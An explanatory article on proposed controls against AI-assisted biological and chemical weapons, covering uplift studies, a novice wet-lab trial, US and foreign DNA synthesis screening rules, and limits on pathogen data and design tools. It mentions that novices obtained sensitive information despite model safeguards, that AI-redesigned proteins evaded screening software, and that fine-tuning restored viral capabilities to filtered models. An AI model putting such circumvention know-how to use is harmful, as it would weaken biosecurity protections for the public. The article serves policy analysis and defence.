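# Proposed controls on military, chemical and biological uses of AI, and on AI threats to democratic government

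## Which weapons and harms are at issue, and where a rule can intervene

Controls on dangerous uses of artificial intelligence (AI) are the laws, treaties, company policies and technical barriers meant to keep AI systems from helping people kill or oppress others on a large scale. Some, such as the screening of DNA orders, are older than today's AI systems. Many date from after 2022, when chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce their own, came into wide use. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are known as frontier models. The same model can help a student with a biology assignment, an army with a list of targets or an interior ministry with a million intercepted messages. This makes controls hard to design, because a rule strict enough to stop the worst use may also stop thousands of ordinary ones.

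### Three kinds of danger

AI companies have worried most that a private individual or small group could use an AI system to make a weapon that used to take a team of trained specialists. Biological weapons dominate this discussion because a contagious agent can spread far beyond where it is released. Chemical weapons, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids, do not reproduce, but they are part of the same problem. Governments and most companies have an interest in stopping such people, so those who make the rule are at least not the ones likely to break it.

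Armed forces can use AI to sort intelligence, propose targets to a commander, or run an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Regulating military use by states is different because the states that write the rules are also the ones the rules would restrain. A state can limit itself or agree on limits with its rivals, but either way it will ask what happens if the others do not keep to them.

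The last danger is that people in power turn AI systems on their own citizens. A government that wants to suppress a population has always needed many officials, police officers and soldiers, some of whom may refuse. Systems that read messages, recognise faces and track movements reduce the number of people who must cooperate, and armed machines could reduce it further. Ordinary law enforcement is weakest against this danger because the people it should restrain may control the police. The remaining checks are legislatures, independent courts and companies that refuse to sell the systems.

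### From knowledge to release

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already bans biological weapons. Its member states agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or the means of delivering them for hostile purposes. The convention has no system for verifying compliance. States negotiated over one in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Most prevention therefore has to come from other measures.

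Those measures can apply at several stages. Someone who wants such a weapon must learn which agent might work and how specialists work with it, then choose a genetic design, either natural or altered. They must then obtain physical material (DNA, cells, chemicals, equipment), produce enough of a working agent, and release it so that it reaches people. The first two stages take place largely on a computer, and AI systems help most there. Language models retrieve and explain information, draft plans and suggest why an experiment failed. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological structures.

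Turning a biological design into a weapon takes much more work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) distinguishes five achievements that public debate often conflates: predicting what a protein does, designing one that works, generating a whole genome, building a viable organism from it, and building an organism with dangerous properties. Researchers have used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, but according to the review, nobody has published a case in which AI designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory confirmed that it worked. The review particularly emphasizes DNA synthesis, which turns a digital sequence into a molecule that can multiply in a living system.

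The points at which a rule can apply do not match the stages one to one. Computing power, for instance, matters when a developer trains the model, long before anyone thinks of a weapon.

| Point of control | What a rule there would govern | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which hazardous biological data researchers publish and developers train on | Researchers, journals, databases, AI developers |
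| Model | Tests before release, blocking of dangerous requests, publication of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, with which anyone can run and alter it) | AI developers |
| Computing power | Sale and use of the chips that large-scale training requires | Chip makers, cloud companies, importers |
| Material | Orders for synthetic DNA, certain chemicals and laboratory equipment | Suppliers |
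| User | Checks of a person's identity and purpose before he or she gets a product or a capability | Suppliers, AI developers, laboratories |

Most of these proposals are a few years old. *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), a set of recommendations for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, proposed testing models for help with chemical weapons, withholding the weights of dangerous models, keeping hazardous information out of training data, and checking the customers and orders of synthesis companies. Production and release hardly appear in the table because an AI rule comes too late at those stages, which are a matter for police, intelligence services and public health authorities.

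Rules can intervene at fewer points against the other two dangers. A ministry can spy on its own population without placing a DNA order that could be screened, and an army usually decides for itself who may use a weapon. Outsiders can therefore mainly regulate chips, models and the terms on which companies sell them.

### Uplift and how researchers measure it

How much a rule on models can achieve depends on how much models add, which is usually called uplift. Uplift is how much further a person can get towards a harmful goal with an AI system than with other available means, such as internet search. A chatbot that repeats information already available in a library may therefore provide no uplift, even if it looks alarming.

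The early evidence was thin. In a 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without a scientific background got chatbots to name candidate pandemic pathogens within an hour, but no control group tried the task with a search engine. Chan and colleagues describe two later controlled studies. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically non-significant gain over the internet alone. RAND compared attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model and found no significant difference in their viability. Later planning trials found larger gains. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of past studies that lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Developers drew on such results in setting the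 thresholds at which they tighten their own safeguards.

The largest effect in a controlled comparison comes from work done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight test sets to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those who could use several frontier models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat the experts on three of the four test sets with an expert baseline. Nearly nine in ten reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

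Accuracy can rise fourfold and still be low. The critical commentary *Novice Uplift?* (2026) puts it at about 5% without a model and 17% with one. On one widely used set of virology troubleshooting questions, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), experts averaged 22%, novices with AI help 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. Answering such questions is also different from doing the laboratory work. In the same article, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the article, part of the difficulty is knowing why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one, a skill that textbooks alone do not teach.

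### The laboratory trial

One large trial has tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026 for the non-profit Active Site. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that check requests or answers and block those judged dangerous.

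Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, so they had to find their own procedures and choose the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

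The primary outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). The AI group did slightly better on other measures. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance), and a larger share completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

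Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a Bayesian model that pools the evidence from all the tasks. They estimate that AI access multiplies the chance of success at a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies in that range, so AI access could slightly reduce the chance of success, have no effect, or more than double it. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

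The trial leaves open the possibility that AI gives some uplift. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team concedes that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result. The trial does suggest that the models of that summer were unlikely to have a very large effect. That surprised many specialists, since experts and practised forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The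 2025 data make a fivefold effect unlikely.

### What the trial leaves open about 2026 models

Developers released four new frontier models during the trial, as a member of the team recalls in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The models in use at the end of 2026 are several generations newer. Whether that matters depends on why the novices failed, and a later study offers evidence on that question.

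*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 study by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. It looked at how participants chose the right pieces of DNA from a set that the organisers supplied, a step that requires no manual skill. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that poor manual skill was the obstacle. Many of the 56, however, had also asked for wrong pieces. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more chose an unsuitable method. That leaves 29 who could have succeeded. The 12 who did are 41% of that group, about twice the rate that the original count implies.

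The bad advice had often come from models, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly phrased questions better. They admit that nobody can know whether the misled participants would have failed at the bench anyway. The reanalysis also doesn't show that novices would get better results in the lab with the improved advice. Still, it weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, that no improvement in the models could help novices overcome their lack of practical skill.

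Other recent evidence is mixed. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND, 2026) finds that many biology tests have become too easy to be informative, and that recent gains are mainly in the difficult tasks that specialists think are relevant to real risks. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models working as agents, which carry out multistep tasks with software tools, match or exceed human experts, and one OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA correctly. By contrast, Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

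No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest equivalent is a small planning exercise that the developer Reflection describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either its own Beam model or an existing competitor, Kimi K3. It concluded that neither model offers material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. The exercise involved no laboratory work, and it measured only the difference between two models, which is less than a regulator needs to know. Reflection says that its own laboratory trials, for more capable models, are at an early stage.

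None of these trials covers everyone who might misuse a model. Chan and colleagues expect people with basic university training in biology to gain more than novices, since they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed. A state programme would gain the least proportionally, though even a modest gain there could matter more in absolute terms. Hong and colleagues also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real offender would have to do, so their trial may overstate as well as understate what a novice could do.

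The METR post proposes a new trial about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is not much for this industry, but it took four people more than a year. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial turns out badly, which is true for a model on the company's own servers but not for one whose weights anyone can download. Rules on material have an advantage over rules on models because they do not depend on how the argument over uplift ends. Anyone making a biological weapon needs physical material, whether or not a chatbot helped.

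### Judging whether a rule is feasible

The practical value of a proposed control depends partly on whom it covers and how easily people can avoid it. A duty on the largest companies in one country leaves out smaller and foreign firms, and a dangerous customer needs only one supplier outside the rule. People can also avoid a control by, for example, splitting an order, lying about their purpose or switching to another model. A rule that only careful criminals escape may still be worth having, since many would-be offenders are not careful.

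The burden on legitimate users deserves the same attention. Vaccine researchers ask many of the questions that a poisoner would ask, and false alarms delay their work. A threshold or test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones this year may also fail to do so two years later, as the saturated biology tests show, so a rule has to include a way to revise it.

The last question is who would enforce a rule. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), written after a meeting of more than 100 experts at Asilomar in California, says that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, but that the industry has often held back when the remedy was to restrict its own valuable models. It proposes a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts decide together which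 capabilities need scrutiny or limits. Such a forum would let them share what they know, but it could not compel a company or a state to act unless governments gave it that power.

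## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories often buy DNA by entering a sequence on a supplier's website, and it arrives by post. Prices can be as low as 7 to 9 cents per base pair (one rung of the DNA ladder), according to *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026), a review of a bill before the US Senate. Under synthesis screening, the supplier checks the order and the customer before making the DNA, or its chemical relative RNA.

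*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a June 2026 strategy from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), points out that the genetic sequences of viruses are usually free online. Physical DNA is not as freely available, and the most developed attempt to control who can buy it is the US National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), which the White House issued on 5 November 2026.

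### One order under the American policy

Under NSTM-6, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, including partners to whom a grant holder passes funds, may buy synthetic DNA only from a certified "Adherent Supplier". For example, a university laboratory with a federal grant that needs a gene for a vaccine project may buy it only from one of these suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, describes what happens next in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026).

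The supplier must run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screening program verified by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nucleotides are the units that make up DNA and RNA, and a typical gene has many hundreds of them, well above the threshold. The program looks for sequences of concern, stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

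The supplier must also verify the customer. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order a piece of a dangerous virus, so the supplier cannot decide on a match alone. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes ordinary screening practice, in which the supplier weighs the match together with what it knows about the customer, then fills, delays or rejects the order. Under NSTM-6, verified screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal bodies such as the FBI, and suppliers report any concern they cannot resolve.

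Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. The previous rules required three, according to Rutgers University's guidance to its researchers. The longer period could help investigators trace a purchase long after the sale.

A benchtop synthesizer would bypass these checks because it prints DNA inside the laboratory, with no order to a supplier. NSTM-6 therefore requires these machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. It allows limited offline use, under conditions that NIST must verify. Earlier American rules covered the sale of the machines but not each job. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, objects that the new requirement applies only to new machines, while many older ones are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them (Wang, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*,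 a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*).

NIST has the largest share of the work. It must write the standards for screening orders and verifying customers, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm that identifies them, and test both screening programs and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. NSTM-6 makes all of this "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

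The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and is fully in force in October 2027. That timetable depends on NIST, because suppliers cannot use a verified screener until NIST has verified one. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to postpone the rule or leave grant holders with few suppliers to buy from.

Recipients of federal funding who violate the policy can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) reports that the July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research carries similar penalties. Because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, universities have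 a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers.

### From voluntary checks to a condition of funding

Private companies started screening before any government asked them to. Scientists had made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and by the middle of the decade companies were developing screening software for voluntary use, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* tested the industry by ordering part of the smallpox genome by post. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, this exposed the risks of an unregulated industry. Suppliers formed the International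 Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol so that a customer refused by one member cannot simply order from another.

The US Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders in 2010. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, this was the first such guidance from any national government. The department revised it in 2023 but kept it voluntary. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

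President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, a wide-ranging order on AI, led to the first screening rule tied to federal funding. Under the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening of April 2024, researchers with federal life sciences funding were to buy only from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers had to check sequences and customers, report suspicious orders and keep records. They vouched for their own compliance in a public statement or a letter to the customer and the funding agency, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies* explains, and nobody had to test whether their screening software worked.

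The framework had two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more against government lists of dangerous agents. From 13 October 2026, the threshold was to fall to 50 nucleotides, and suppliers were also to look for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they do not come from a listed organism, and for short pieces that a customer could combine into something dangerous. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes both stages as plans because political events superseded them.

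President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which made it unclear whether the framework still applied. His Executive Order 14292 of 5 May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, strengthen enforcement and address research that receives no federal money. The replacement came 15 months late, and the framework nominally remained in place in the meantime. On 2 October 2026, eleven days before the second stage was due, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram 2026) noted that the government had still not issued the guidance companies needed to apply it. NSTM-6 now gives NIST a longer list of tasks than the one officials failed to finish for the framework.

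Even so, Endy calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Under the 2024 framework, a careless supplier could sign the same statement as a careful one.

### Whether the software recognises redesigned proteins

Verification also matters because screening software has had a serious weakness. It traditionally compares an order with known dangerous sequences, but biological design tools can produce a protein whose sequence differs substantially from the natural one and which may still do the same thing. Wittmann and colleagues from Microsoft, screening companies and other organisations studied this problem in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025.

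Researchers used AI design software to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, then tested whether DNA suppliers' screening programs would flag the corresponding DNA. The programs detected the natural proteins well but the redesigned ones unreliably, and some programs did much worse than others. After developers updated the software, it caught on average about 97% of the versions that the researchers considered most likely to work like the originals.

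The work was done entirely on computers. The study did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies distributed their fixes before it was published, as the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes. The 97% applies only to the versions predicted most likely to work, and those predictions can be wrong in either direction. Missing a redesigned toxin that no longer works does no harm.

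The figure also covers only one set of programs, tested against the design tools of one period. The Hindustan Times article argues that screening needs a permanent budget for updates and for checks that suppliers install them. Mehta and Hopkins go further and warn that AI tools could soon make screening against fixed lists obsolete. They favour standards that measure what a program can detect and take account of what a sequence does. NIST has worked on such tests for several years and in 2025 published a comparison of screening tools on a common set of sequences. NSTM-6 lets NIST make passing a test a condition of certification.

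A supplier with good screening software can still fill a bad order, since its staff have to judge the customer. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose a broader measure for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, which is that 90% of suppliers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030. They also want policies and disclosures to leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. A regulator that follows this advice cannot publish everything it learns from its tests, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the system works.

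### Buyers without federal money

NSTM-6 is a condition on federal grants. It therefore needs no new law from Congress, but it does not bind companies, private laboratories or individuals that take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The rule applies mainly to buyers whose purchases are already reviewed by biosafety officers and grant administrators.

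The policy calls for agencies to implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but NTI finds no mechanism for this. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may decide it is simpler to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, but a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to take on the cost. A future administration could also revise the policy without a vote in Congress.

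Proposals for a wider duty to screen orders date back at least to the Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, identifies it as the first to propose mandatory standards (ARI, 2026). Two current bipartisan bills are meant to cover the suppliers that NSTM-6 cannot reach.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, whoever funds the purchase. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would also set up a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and more flexible rules. The government would also have to review all federal powers over biosecurity, plan how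 to fill the gaps, and begin carrying out the plan under existing law.

The House bill is H.R. 10197. ChinaTalk describes a House bill by Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan, presumably the same one, as narrower than the Senate's. A narrower bill gives committees less to disagree about, but it would postpone the wider review of federal powers.

NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants the sponsors to merge them. Under its proposal, the merged bill would cover suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, including their sales to foreign customers. Commerce would have one year from enactment to issue binding rules and would review them every two years, whereas NSTM-6 requires a review only every four. NIST would get clear legal authority to verify screening programs, including against AI-designed sequences. NTI hopes for enactment early in the next Congress, which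 convenes in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Support for a law is unusually broad. An open letter published on 3 June 2026, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, called on legislators to make screening compulsory. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and national security specialists from both parties, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter (FAI, 2026). Endy signed, as did David Baker, who won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. Other signatories included senior figures from the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, and the chief executive of Aclid, which sells screening services.

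The AI executives gave up little by signing, since the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers, not model developers, as ChinaTalk observes. The DNA makers' signatures are stronger evidence of support, because their companies would have to obey the law. They also have a commercial reason to want a law, since companies that already screen compete with others that save money by not screening. Ansa's chief executive, Gammack, argues against leaving screening to goodwill in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

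### Rules in other countries and the foreign supplier

Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have each taken a different route. Mehta and Hopkins, who compare them, wrote before NSTM-6 appeared.

| Jurisdiction | Whom the rule covers | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (NSTM-6) | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and through them their suppliers | Loss of funding, up to five years' exclusion, False Claims Act | Issued November 2026, full force October 2027 |
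| United Kingdom | Suppliers and users, as voluntary guidance | None comparable to the American funding condition | Published October 2024 |
| European Union (proposed Biotech Act) | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Audits by member states, fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand (Gene Technology Bill) | Private suppliers as well as public bodies | A regulator would set the details | Stalled |

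The European proposal would close the gap in the American policy because it regulates the seller regardless of who pays. But it relies on member states for enforcement, and they could differ in how strictly they audit. New Zealand's bill also covers the private sector, but it has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms. The American bills could also stall if sponsors attach them to more controversial legislation.

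None of these rules applies everywhere, and critics of national screening laws argue that a determined customer will order from abroad. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026) that there are more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, and that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of them. Some of the others may screen without saying so. Zakaria and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to governments that have not yet considered the question, rather than to active resistance. About 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. China has no national screening rule, though two of its large suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the industry consortium and attest that they screen.

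Mehta and Hopkins reply that the United States can use its market to achieve much of what a treaty would. American buyers make perhaps 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, according to market-research estimates. Foreign companies would have to meet American standards to sell to them, and the two researchers think this could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders.

Their estimate assumes that the United States will adopt a screening rule for its whole market, which it has not yet done, and that foreign suppliers will apply American standards to at least some of their other customers. A supplier could instead screen only its American orders, and suppliers that sell nothing to the United States would have no reason to change. The rule would therefore reduce unscreened orders abroad but not eliminate them, and some analysts also want Washington and Beijing to reach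 an understanding on screening.

### Costs, false alarms and the advantage of large companies

Suppliers that do not screen save money, which is the main economic objection to voluntary screening and also an objection to any rule that covers only part of the market. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls the cost of screening modest but says that some companies in the United States and many abroad avoid it, which gives them an advantage over those that pay. The preamble to NSTM-6 acknowledges the same problem. Requiring every supplier to screen would remove this advantage within the United States, but suppliers would probably pass the cost on to customers. The requirement also would not fund NIST's tests or the extra biosafety work that Esvelt foresees at universities.

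False alarms may be a greater burden than the price of the software. Almost everyone who orders DNA has a legitimate purpose, so most of the people flagged will be innocent, even if the software is accurate. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them from someone dangerous, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Its staff would have to sort through about 1,000 false alarms to find the dangerous order. Setting a low minimum length for the DNA to be screened can make this worse, because harmless organisms share many short stretches of DNA with their dangerous relatives.

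Suppliers usually deal with false alarms by checking the customer. A known laboratory with a documented project can clear up a match quickly, and a common NIST algorithm could spare it from explaining the same order differently to each supplier. New companies, independent researchers and scientists in countries that the supplier knows little about are harder to check. Monrad and colleagues' goals for 2030 include low cost and little friction for legitimate customers, as well as screening by more than 80% of suppliers. The number of false alarms under NSTM-6 will depend on standards that NIST has yet to write. The direct reports to the FBI make accuracy more important, since a mistake could bring an innocent scientist to the attention of the police.

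Esvelt, by contrast, argues that the rule catches too little. Orders below 50 nucleotides escape it, and a supplier does not normally know what a customer has bought elsewhere. A lower threshold would produce more false alarms, and a shared record of purchases would expose confidential research to competitors. Officials knew of the problem, since the second stage of the 2024 framework was to require some way to detect related short orders. Gronvall adds that researchers can alter existing DNA without ordering a whole gene. She thinks screening is necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

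A last concern is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. Large suppliers can afford lawyers and screening departments, and may welcome requirements that small competitors struggle to meet. Companies that sell screening services gain even more directly, since the law would require people to buy their product. Mehta and Hopkins recognise this danger but argue that public NIST standards and a competitive market in outside screening services would let a small supplier comply without building its own system. Openly developed tools could also help, such as the Common Mechanism, a shared baseline for screening described in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

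That answer holds only if small suppliers have several verified programs to choose from. Mehta and Hopkins themselves warn that requiring outside screening too soon could shrink the market. If NIST has verified only one or two commercial products when the policy takes full effect in October 2027, their makers will be able to charge high prices, and small suppliers may stop selling to federally funded customers.

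## Restricting pathogen data, publications and biological design tools

DNA suppliers can screen a design only when someone orders the DNA to build it. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a report for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), places this synthesis screening among the last checkpoints before a hazard exists and argues against relying on it alone. Earlier checks could apply to a biological design tool's training data, to the tool itself, or to the publication of dangerous experiments, and each would restrict something biologists normally share.

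The most detailed proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), would sort new data about pathogens into five "Biosecurity Data Levels" and limit access to the upper ones. The US government has so far taken a different approach, with a July 2026 policy on high-risk biology that restricts laboratory work but not most work on computers.

### Small tools, often published in full

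The best-known chatbots run on the servers of large companies, which can see users' questions and refuse to answer them. Many biological design tools come from university groups, which commonly publish the code and weights. Anyone can then run and alter a private copy, and the developer cannot monitor what people do with it.

Design tools can also take little computing power to train. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins that do not exist in nature, took about 2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, took roughly 650 times as many. Rivera thinks designing new proteins could be more hazardous than predicting structures, which is one reason he considers computing power a poor guide to a tool's risk.

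Keeping the weights private hinders biologists more than it hinders most chatbot users. Laboratories often fine-tune a published tool by training it further on their own data, and they need the weights to do so. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, researchers complained in an open letter that even the peer reviewers could not examine it properly. Others had already spent time and money rebuilding AlphaFold 2 as an open tool.

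Design tools are also harder to test than chatbots. They have few equivalents to the uplift trials used for chatbots, and accuracy scores are a poor measure of risk. Some developers argue that a design is not a hazard until somebody makes it, and that most designs fail in the laboratory. Rivera accepts this for current tools but expects better ones to produce a working design in fewer attempts.

He considers four ways to reduce the risk. The first is managed access, in which users reach a tool through an online service while the developer keeps the model's weights. He thinks this is premature for current tools, because specialists have not agreed on which threats it should prevent, few academic groups could pay for the servers, and protein designers are poorly placed to judge which strangers to trust. If riskier tools appear, he would like the US Department of Energy's national laboratories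 to host them.

Rivera is more favourable to the other options. Rivera would limit data access controls to sensitive or potentially high-consequence datasets and supplement them by filtering training data. Extra review would begin when a tool shows a dangerous capability that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would help to define. Rivera also wants synthesis screening improved to recognise AI-generated sequences.

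NTI is now more willing to manage access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, describes a framework with four risk levels that NTI's Carter and Butchello published in January 2026. Anyone could use a very low-risk tool, such as one that predicts how proteins interact, without checks. Users of a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with laboratory data would have to provide documents about their project and be overseen by their institution. This answers part of Rivera's objection, since most tools would stay open, but it doesn't settle who pays. The commentator, who sits on promotion committees, adds that these committees reward scientists for publishing code and weights and would give little credit for a managed release.

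A cheaper arrangement would use checks that universities already make. *Know your scientist* proposes that research institutions vouch for users, while the sites that host the tools screen outputs where they can and watch for suspicious patterns over time. Hosting sites could set these requirements in their terms of service without waiting for a law. Independent researchers would need another way to prove who they are, and users could still get the same model from a site without such terms.

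### Models trained without viral data

Some developers have tried to make open tools safer by leaving out the training data that would make them dangerous. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without viral proteins. It was much worse than a small version trained without this filter at predicting how well variants of a virus would thrive, but its general performance hardly changed. Evo 2's developers trained their genome model without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model did poorly on similar predictions for viruses that infect humans.

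Further training can undo some of the exclusion's effect. According to Rivera, researchers fine-tuned Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, on the missing kind of viral genomes shortly after Evo's release. Several of the researchers behind the data levels later tested Evo 2 by fine-tuning it on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The fine-tuned model predicted unseen sequences from such viruses better than the original did, and it was also better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. These gains were in computer predictions and do not show that the model could design a working virus.

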